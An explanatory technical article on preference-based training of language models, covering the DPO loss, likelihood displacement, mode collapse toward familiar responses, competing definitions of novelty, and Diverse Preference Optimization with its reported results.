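# Training objectives that reward novel good responses in preference-based alignment of language models

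## How preference training works and what counts as a novel response

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. A human or another AI system judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training then adjusts the model to favour that response. Developers use it to make models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. A popular form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), mostly strengthens good responses that the model already tends to give. Since about 2024, researchers have proposed changes that favour good responses the model rarely or never gives. Most of these proposals build on the same few equations, but their definitions of a novel response differ.

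### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

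$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response, and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens before the $k$-th. Researchers call the model $\pi_\theta$ a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

A model's distribution of responses can be very lopsided. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to invent a random person. The first name was Astrid more than 10% of the time.

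Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example responses. The loss, which training minimizes, is $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averaged over the examples, so lowering it makes the examples more probable. SFT treats every example as a target, so it cannot mark a response as bad. Developers then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and later training measures changes in probability against it.

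### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to one prompt. To turn such pairs into something a model can learn from, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for the outcomes of pairwise contests. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

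$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. This formula is a strong assumption about preferences, because no set of scores can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that developers often have no way to check whether a given dataset fits the formula.

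The older route from preferences to a trained model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$ by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. They then train the policy to earn a high score without moving too far from the reference model:

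$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

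This objective has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, according to Pan and colleagues. At 0.1, a response that scores one point more than another gains a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, in relative odds. But the factor multiplies whatever probability the reference model gave, which is one source of the tilt towards familiar responses.

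### The DPO loss and its gradient

DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation above to express the reward through the policy it leads to:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it sums over all possible responses. It is also the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models' probabilities:

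$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big],\qquad \Delta_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference model, $\Delta_l$ is the same change for the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference pairs.

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the trained model, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. It therefore depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. A response that rises from one in a million to about one in 7,000 has the same implicit reward as one that rises from 0.1% to 15%, because each has become roughly 150 times as probable. Since the probability of a response is a product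 over tokens, the implicit reward is a sum of one contribution per token. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses this form to pick out better training samples from a weak model.

The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(\nabla_\theta\Delta_w-\nabla_\theta\Delta_l)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)$$

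Here $m$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. Training moves against the gradient, so the term $\nabla_\theta\Delta_w$ raises the probability of the preferred response from its value under the reference model, and the negative term $-\nabla_\theta\Delta_l$ lowers that of the rejected response. The weight $\sigma(-m)$, which lies between 0 and 1, scales both terms. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. The weight falls to 0.27 when the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 1, and rises to 0.73 when the rejected response's is higher by 1. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

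DPO does not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more probable. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 5, and that of the rejected one falls by 5. The lead, which is $\beta$ times the difference between these changes, is 1. If the preferred response instead falls by 5 and the rejected one by 15, the lead is still 1 and the loss is the same. The second case is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how DPO tends to drive both probabilities towards zero.

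When preference training lowers the probability of the preferred response, some other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues trained small and mid-sized models on single prompts with one-word answers, and found that teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In a more practical test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the effect to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response helps, though removing the similar pairs worked better in their experiments. Marking a rare good response as preferred therefore does not guarantee that the model will give it more often.

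### On-policy and off-policy data

Responses written by the model being trained are on-policy data, and responses from elsewhere are off-policy data. In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes both responses and people compare them. Developers often prefer to reuse public datasets, whose responses were written by other models or people. Rafailov and colleagues suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on such a dataset's preferred responses, to narrow the mismatch between the model and the data. Online variants instead draw new responses from the model as it changes during training.

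Who wrote the training responses appears to matter. *CroCo* (2026), which applies preference training across languages, compared DPO on a model's own responses with DPO on another model's. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on its own responses. When it was trained on responses from aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to who wrote the responses rather than to their quality, but aya-3B is also the smaller model, so this comparison alone cannot fully separate the two.

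Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a dataset with pairs in which the model being trained had written the rejected response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline, the length-corrected score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poorer. With the good preferred responses, the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points. Because the on-policy responses were all rejected ones, the experiment doesn't show who should write the preferred responses, a question that several novelty-seeking methods address.

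Papers define "on-policy" differently. *P²-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing hallucination, counts a response as on-policy whenever the reference model gives it more than some small probability, even if another model or a person wrote it. The more common definition depends on whether the model itself generated the response, which keeps the question of who wrote it separate from how probable it is under the model.

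### Perplexity

To say how unexpected a text is to a model, researchers mostly use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gave every token a probability of one in a hundred. Perplexity's averaging over tokens matters because the joint probability of a text shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in a thousand, and fifty tokens at 0.8 each have one of about one in 70,000. The longer text still has the lower perplexity, 1.25 compared with 2, because its tokens are more probable on average.

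Perplexities from different studies are hard to compare. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face warns in its guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* that the way a model splits text into tokens affects the value. In the guide's example, the same model scores either 19.44 or 16.44 on the same text, depending on how much context each token gets. Formulas also differ between studies. As printed, the measure in *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) does not divide by length, so long answers score as more surprising. The formula in *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds token probabilities where the standard definition multiplies them, though this may just be a misprint.

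### Four meanings of "novel"

In Lyu and colleagues' method, weaker and stronger models train one another. A response counts as familiar to a model if that model wrote it and unfamiliar if another model did.

In a second sense, a response is novel if the model being trained is unlikely to produce it. One of the measures that Lanchantin and colleagues use is $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which needs no other responses for comparison. The "surprise" score of Ismayilzada and colleagues is similar, but they compute it with a different and larger model, Gemma-2-27B, so it measures how unlikely a response is under that model rather than the one being trained.

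A response can also be novel relative to other responses to the same prompt. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) call this "deviation" and define it as the degree to which a training sample differs from all others for its prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues measure how rare a response's words are among the responses to the prompt. Ismayilzada and colleagues use "diversity" for the average distance in meaning between a response and the others. They use "novelty" for how far the spread of meaning among a text's own words departs from what is usual for the prompt. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, a text whose words are unusually close in meaning also scores as novel.

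The last meaning of novelty depends on how much the comparisons collected so far reveal about a response. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) want the model to try responses that neither the initial model nor the existing preference data cover well, since a judgement on one of those is likely to be the most informative.

These meanings can pick four different winners. Suppose a user asks what to do with stale bread, and there are four candidate answers, with invented figures:

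| Answer | Author | Probability under the model being trained | Average distance from the other three | Past comparisons of this suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blitz it into breadcrumbs." | Another model | 20% | 0.4 | 900 |
| "Croutons, obviously, and be reckless with the garlic." | The model itself | 0.001% | 0.4 | 700 |
| "Put it on the compost heap." | The model itself | 15% | 0.8 | 400 |
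| "Soak it in egg and milk for French toast." | The model itself | 25% | 0.4 | 2 |

The breadcrumbs answer is novel if novelty depends on who wrote it, although the model would have suggested breadcrumbs one time in five. The croutons answer is the least probable, but only because of its wording; the idea is ordinary. The compost answer differs most from the others because they are all recipes, and it would no longer stand out if the other three were about gardening. The French toast answer is the model's most likely response, but it is novel in that it has rarely been compared with other answers, which can happen when the preference data came from another model. In online training it would soon stop being novel, because the policy would keep producing it and judges would compare it many times.

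### Why novelty needs a test of quality

A fifth answer, "bread lamp seven of of blue", would be less probable than the croutons answer and more distant than the compost answer, and no judge has compared it with another answer. Novelty alone is worthless because nearly all improbable strings of words are gibberish. Every method therefore combines its measure of novelty with a test of quality, and is subject to the judge's errors.

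Methods differ in where they test for quality. Lanchantin and colleagues choose the preferred response in each pair by taking the rarest of those whose reward is close to the best in the pool. Chung and colleagues add deviation to the training objective, so it applies to responses that have already won a comparison. Ismayilzada and colleagues do the same with a weighted sum of diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. A high surprise score can offset a low quality score in this sum, so the method depends heavily on the human ratings that decided which response was preferred. Xie and colleagues let the model try uncertain responses first and rely on later feedback to penalize the bad ones.

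A perplexity test can also work against novelty. When several weak models generate candidate answers for a stronger one, Lyu and colleagues keep the answer with the lowest perplexity under the stronger model, because high perplexity may indicate noise. The stronger model then learns from a response that is unfamiliar in the sense that another model wrote it, but is also the least unexpected of the candidates.

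## Why ordinary preference training favours familiar responses

The training objective itself favours familiar responses, because even a policy that optimises it perfectly keeps the reference model's odds between equally good responses. How developers collect preference pairs and how DPO shifts probability during training both add to this bias.

### The optimum keeps the old odds

Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible policy in a few steps. Writing the KL divergence as an average and dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

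$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward term fits inside the logarithm as $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, gives a probability distribution, $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\log Z(x)$$

The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. For any two responses A and B, $Z(x)$ cancels:

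$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;\exp\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

If A and B have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.005, and every other response has a reward one point lower. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 99% and B about 1%. B's probability has roughly doubled, but A is still 100 times as likely.

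To become as likely as A, B needs a reward that is higher by $\beta\log 100$, or about 0.46. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would have to prefer B to A 61% of the time. If judges comparing the two directly are evenly split, the average DPO loss is lowest when both log-probabilities change by the same amount, which again leaves the odds at 100 to 1. Any preference for familiar text among the judges would shift the odds further towards A.

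Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this doesn't help rare answers whose reward merely equals that of common ones, because $\beta$ only scales the difference in reward. When rewards differ slightly, a low $\beta$ reduces diversity further. At $\beta = 0.001$, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000, so one answer gets nearly all the probability.

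The derivation also assumes that the policy can take any form, which a real network cannot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards the achievable policy that gives valid answers most often, even if it produces few of the different valid answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterbalance that needs careful tuning. If A and B earn equal reward, a policy that always answers A earns as much as one that divides its answers between them.

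### Rare answers seldom reach a training pair

Developers who build pairs from the model's own responses usually sample a pool for each prompt and pick a good and a bad response from it. In a pool of 16, A is almost certain to appear, while B appears in only $1-0.995^{16}$, or about 8%, of pools. Pools that contain B usually also contain about eight copies of A that score just as well. If the developers break ties at random, B becomes the preferred response in about 1% of pools, which matches its share of the good answers' probability. Picking the best of many samples therefore also preserves the model's original odds of producing A rather than B.

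### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Even when B is the preferred response in a pair, training can make it rarer while the loss falls, an effect called likelihood displacement. Displacement is sometimes harmless. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" on a single prompt, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as in their experiment with refusals. Displacement probably matters most where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO lowered performance in mathematics and reasoning.

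Razin and colleagues predict which pairs cause displacement by summing the model's internal representations along each response. Their score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum, so it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from several models, at five levels of this score. The preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring sets and became more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, barely predicted displacement.

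Displacement also occurs on held-out test data, as *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports. It can also persist as training continues. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a dataset of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 judged the trained model better than the starting model 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four.

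The same work gives a theoretical reason. The DPO loss can also be derived from a different objective, which penalises drift from the reference model only on responses in the dataset, so nothing in it keeps other responses near the reference model. If one of those other responses scores at least as high as those in the dataset, which is likely because there are so many, the objective's optimum gives every dataset response at most 37% of its reference probability. The loss also permits other solutions, so this does not prove that training will reach these ones.

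### Where the probability goes

When training makes a rejected response less likely, much of the lost probability can go to whatever the model already favours. A language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. After the preferred and rejected responses diverge, training only pushes down the rejected response's tokens. This lowers the score of each rejected token and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most.

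Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the rejected response used the third. One large training step, of size 1, changes them to about 78%, 22% and 0.2%. The rejected token loses less than a point, but the most likely token gains about eight, nearly all of them from the second token, which was not rejected. Because the network uses the same parameters for every text, the change can also affect other responses.

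*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one the model is most confident in. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes the effect to DPO pushing down the probability of rejected answers. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the effect is worse when the rejected answers are off-policy and therefore improbable from the start, and making them more likely before DPO reduces it. In the example, if the rejected token had started at 29%, most of the probability that moved would have come from that token.

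Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, had given an earlier account of these dynamics. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, degradation of training into mere suppression of them, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset. With $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, they show that

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

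If the preferred response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, a small absolute change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as the same change in the preferred one's. This imbalance depends partly on the units. The loss is equally sensitive to changes in the two log-probabilities, and the appendix to *3D-Properties* finds token-level gradients of similar size. So the ratio alone cannot explain why preferred responses become less likely. Yan and colleagues also point to the tokens and patterns that the two responses share.

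In their toy model, a small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. The preferred responses first became likelier and then declined, while the two responses that never appeared in the data gained. The experiments with real language models were less tidy. Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems with preferred and rejected responses from different sources, and GPT-4 marked the results:

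| Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Preferred log-probability per token, before and after | Answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | −0.360 → −0.363 | 47.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Model's own | −1.431 → −1.273 | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | −0.346 → −0.344 | 44.5% |
| Dataset solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | −1.284 → −1.227 | 46.6% |

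The preferred responses became less likely only when the model had written both responses in the pair, and that setting gave the best result. Training the model to prefer the dataset's solutions to its own attempts made those unfamiliar solutions more likely but did not improve the score. Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy data to the rejected responses, whose likelihood fell least in that setting. Qwen1.5-7B is also a much smaller model, so the quality of its answers may account for part of the difference.

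### How an added SFT term helps

The usual remedy adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, with a weight $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss is 0.474 whether the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change by $+2$ and $-3$ or by $-3$ and $-8$, respectively. The SFT term makes the total loss $5\gamma$ higher in the second case. It also keeps pushing up the preferred response's log-probability after DPO's push has weakened. DPO's push has strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the preferred response's lead in implicit reward. With $\beta=0.1$, this strength falls from 0.05 at the start of training to less than 0.005 once the lead reaches 3, while the SFT push stays at $\gamma$.

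The SFT term protects the preferred response but little else. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds an SFT term. The preferred responses kept roughly their original probability. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from suppressing the rejected ones, whose probability per token fell by a factor of about a million. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting requests into five categories, which the preference data did not cover, fell by 30 points. Yuan did not run a comparison without the SFT term, so the cause of that drop is unknown.

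Nor does the term change which responses training favours. If A is the preferred response in nearly every pair, the SFT term strengthens A.

### A higher likelihood is not always better

A fall in the preferred response's probability does not always make a model worse. In 2024, Shi, Land and colleagues, in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related losses. They used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other systems. The best results came at intermediate likelihoods of the preferred responses. Pushing the likelihood higher, or widening the gap to the rejected responses, often made the answers worse. Adding an SFT term did not remove the problem, because it could itself push the likelihood too high.

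Models that gave the preferred responses a lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, though this doesn't show that their answers to a single prompt were more varied. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood did better on factual questions. Shi and colleagues suggest that slightly lower likelihoods help models generalise, but the evidence is a correlation across training runs and settings.

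They also found two signs that the process had gone too far. The first was a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. In DPO runs, this entropy first rose and then fell, and answers often started to get worse at the turning point. The second, seen with a different loss, was a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens. The model then picked unlikely tokens more often, which can lead to errors such as switching between languages.

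### Repeated training on a model's own outputs

Small losses can accumulate, even by chance alone, when each new model is trained on the last one's responses. Suppose developers sample 200 responses to a prompt, fit the next model to their exact frequencies, and discard the older data. B has a probability of 0.5%, so it is missing from 37% of such samples. Once it is missing, it cannot return, because no later model will produce it. Over many rounds, responses disappear one after another in this way.

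Keeping earlier data prevents this kind of collapse. If developers add each batch to a growing pool and fit the model to all of it, successive batches make up a half, a third, then a quarter of the pool. The variance that these batches add to B's share is proportional to $\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{16}+\dots$, which never exceeds about two thirds of the variance from one round of replacement. The drift therefore stays bounded, and B can't vanish if the original data contained it.

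Old data give less protection when the training signal favours common responses. Suppose the odds of response A over response B are 100 to 1, and A scores just 0.05 more. With $\beta=0.1$, one round of ideal preference training multiplies those odds by 1.65. If developers then use the trained model as the new reference model, the next round multiplies them by 1.65 again, and after ten rounds they reach almost 15,000 to 1. Keeping the original reference model would stop this compounding, but keeping old responses in the dataset would not change the scores that cause it.

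Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a training method that favours common answers. A copy of the model is given one of the model's own correct answers and guides training on its other attempts. The method most strongly reinforces attempts that resemble the given answer, which is usually a common one. The researchers prove that even the ideal result of this training can make the likelier of two correct answers more likely still relative to the other. Ideal reinforcement learning keeps their relative odds the same if both receive equal rewards.

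In a simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation collapsed onto the group that the model already slightly favoured, however strong the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning with any KL penalty covered both groups. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems, and it failed completely on a test that required less common routes. Self-distillation is not DPO, so the result does not show that repeated DPO must collapse in this way.

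### What a reward for novelty could change

A novelty bonus can directly offset a familiar answer's head start. In the example, B would need a bonus of 0.46 to cancel A's. GX-Chen and colleagues use this principle to raise the rewards of rare good answers, so that the ideal policy gives all good answers the same probability. The test of quality is essential because these bonuses can be large. A string a billion times less likely than A would get a bonus of about 2.1, enough to outweigh a two-point deficit in quality.

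Choosing rare responses for the pairs can help less, because a response must be sampled before it can be chosen. If developers chose B whenever it appeared in a pool of 16 samples, it would win about 8% of pools instead of 1%. To do better, they would need larger pools, deliberate exploration or responses from another author. For the same reason, selection can protect a response from collapse while it still appears occasionally, but cannot recover one that has disappeared.

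Displacement would remain, because the probability of a rare preferred response can fall as easily as that of a common one, even as its lead over the rejected response grows. Razin and colleagues' findings about similar pairs suggest that choosing pairs of very different responses might reduce displacement. A term that rewards low probability under the current policy could make it worse, because training could improve the objective by making the preferred response even rarer, whereas an SFT term rewards making it more likely. To prevent this, developers need to calculate the novelty score before training and hold it fixed.

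## Choosing rare good responses as the preferred half of a pair

Lanchantin and colleagues introduced Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) in 2025. It changes how developers choose preference pairs but keeps the DPO loss, so likelihood displacement can still occur.

### How DivPO builds a pair

For each prompt, the model being trained writes a pool of $N$ responses, and a reward model scores them. DPO on such a pool usually sets the highest-scoring response against the lowest-scoring one. DivPO instead forms two sets with a threshold $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5. If $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst scores in the pool, the sets are

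$$\text{high}=\{y: r(y)\ge r_{\max}-\rho\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\},\qquad \text{low}=\{y: r(y)\le r_{\min}+\rho\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\}$$

The most unusual response in the high-reward set becomes the preferred one, and the most common response in the low-reward set becomes the rejected one. Training then applies the DPO loss to this pair. The threshold $\rho$ is a fraction of the range of scores, not of the number of responses, so a single very low-scoring response widens the range and lets weaker responses into the high-reward set. At $\rho=0$ the pair is the same as DPO's, and at $\rho=0.5$ the two sets cover the whole pool.

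Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity. The first is the negative log-probability of a response under the model. The second is the average frequency of a response's words within its set of responses, where a lower average means a rarer response. For the third, they asked a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, to pick the most and least unusual responses from a list.

Suppose a user wants a name for a rowing boat, and the model writes six answers, with invented figures:

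| Answer | Reward | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Sea Breeze" | 0.90 | −2 |
| "Wave Dancer" | 0.84 | −3 |
| "Second Mortgage" | 0.76 | −7 |
| "Gloaming Ennui" | 0.54 | −9 |
| "My Boat" | 0.22 | −4 |
| "Boat name:" | 0.10 | −8 |

DPO uses the highest-scoring answer, "Sea Breeze", as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring answer, "Boat name:", as the rejected one. The scores span 0.80, so with $\rho=0.25$ the high-reward set contains the three answers that score at least 0.70, and the low-reward set contains the two that score at most 0.30. From these sets, DivPO selects "Second Mortgage" as the preferred response and "My Boat" as the rejected one. With $\rho=0.05$, each set contains only one answer, so DivPO selects the same pair as DPO. With $\rho=0.5$, "Gloaming Ennui" enters the high-reward set and becomes the preferred response because it is the least probable answer in that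 set.

DPO's pair raises the probability of a name that the model already gives 14% of the time and lowers the probability of an answer that it gives 0.03% of the time. The squeezing effect implies that lowering the probability of such an unlikely answer mostly raises that of the model's most likely answer. DivPO instead lowers the probability of "My Boat", which the model gives 1.8% of the time, and this should reduce the side effect. But DivPO does not compare "Second Mortgage" with "Sea Breeze", because both are in the high-reward set. "Second Mortgage", the rarer name, gains on "Sea Breeze" only because "Sea Breeze" is not in the pair.

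### Random people

Lanchantin and colleagues first tested DivPO on a single prompt, which asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON. The reward is 1 for valid JSON with all three attributes and 0 otherwise. All valid personas therefore score the same, and in this experiment the researchers paired rare valid personas, as the preferred responses, with common valid ones. They also added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to keep outputs in the required format. The DPO baseline used only this second kind of pair.

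The researchers then drew 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of distinct values of each attribute by the number of valid outputs. Averaged over the three attributes, this diversity score was 24.07% for the starting model, 8.54% after online DPO and 54.14% after online DivPO with the word-frequency measure. The paper's abstract gives the gain over online DPO as 45.6%, but that is the difference in percentage points. The online DivPO score was more than six times as high. A reward model rated personas from the online DPO and online DivPO models about equally.

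The starting model's 24.07% is not directly comparable with the other figures. Only 45.51% of its outputs were valid, so its score covers about 4,550 personas instead of nearly 10,000, and the share of distinct values tends to fall as a sample grows. The starting model gave about 1,100 distinct values per attribute, online DPO about 850 and online DivPO about 5,400. Offline DPO scored lower than the starting model, at 20.44%, but gave more distinct values, about 2,000. Online DPO reduced both the share and the number of distinct values. Longer training may have deepened this collapse, because the evaluated online DPO model had trained for 400 steps and the offline one for 50.

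### Keywords and stories

The next task has no fixed set of valid answers. The model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 5,000 titles and used a reward model called ArmoRM to choose the pairs. ArmoRM also judged the trained models on 1,000 new titles. With log-probability as the measure of rarity, they found:

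| Model | Distinct words in 16 answers | Mean reward | Wins against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8 | 0.118 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 26.2 | 0.175 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.1$ | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.2$ | 44.4 | 0.165 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.3$ | 54.3 | 0.165 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.4$ | 64.6 | 0.158 | 53.7% |
| DivPO, $\rho=0.5$ | 72.1 | 0.145 | 39.7% |

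At $\rho=0.3$, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its mean reward was 6.4% lower. The win rate fell more, from 83.5% to 67.7%. Mean rewards also overstate how well all the trained models did compared with the starting model, because the researchers gave a score of zero to any answer without exactly five words. This probably explains why DivPO at $\rho=0.5$ had a higher mean reward than the starting model but lost most comparisons with it.

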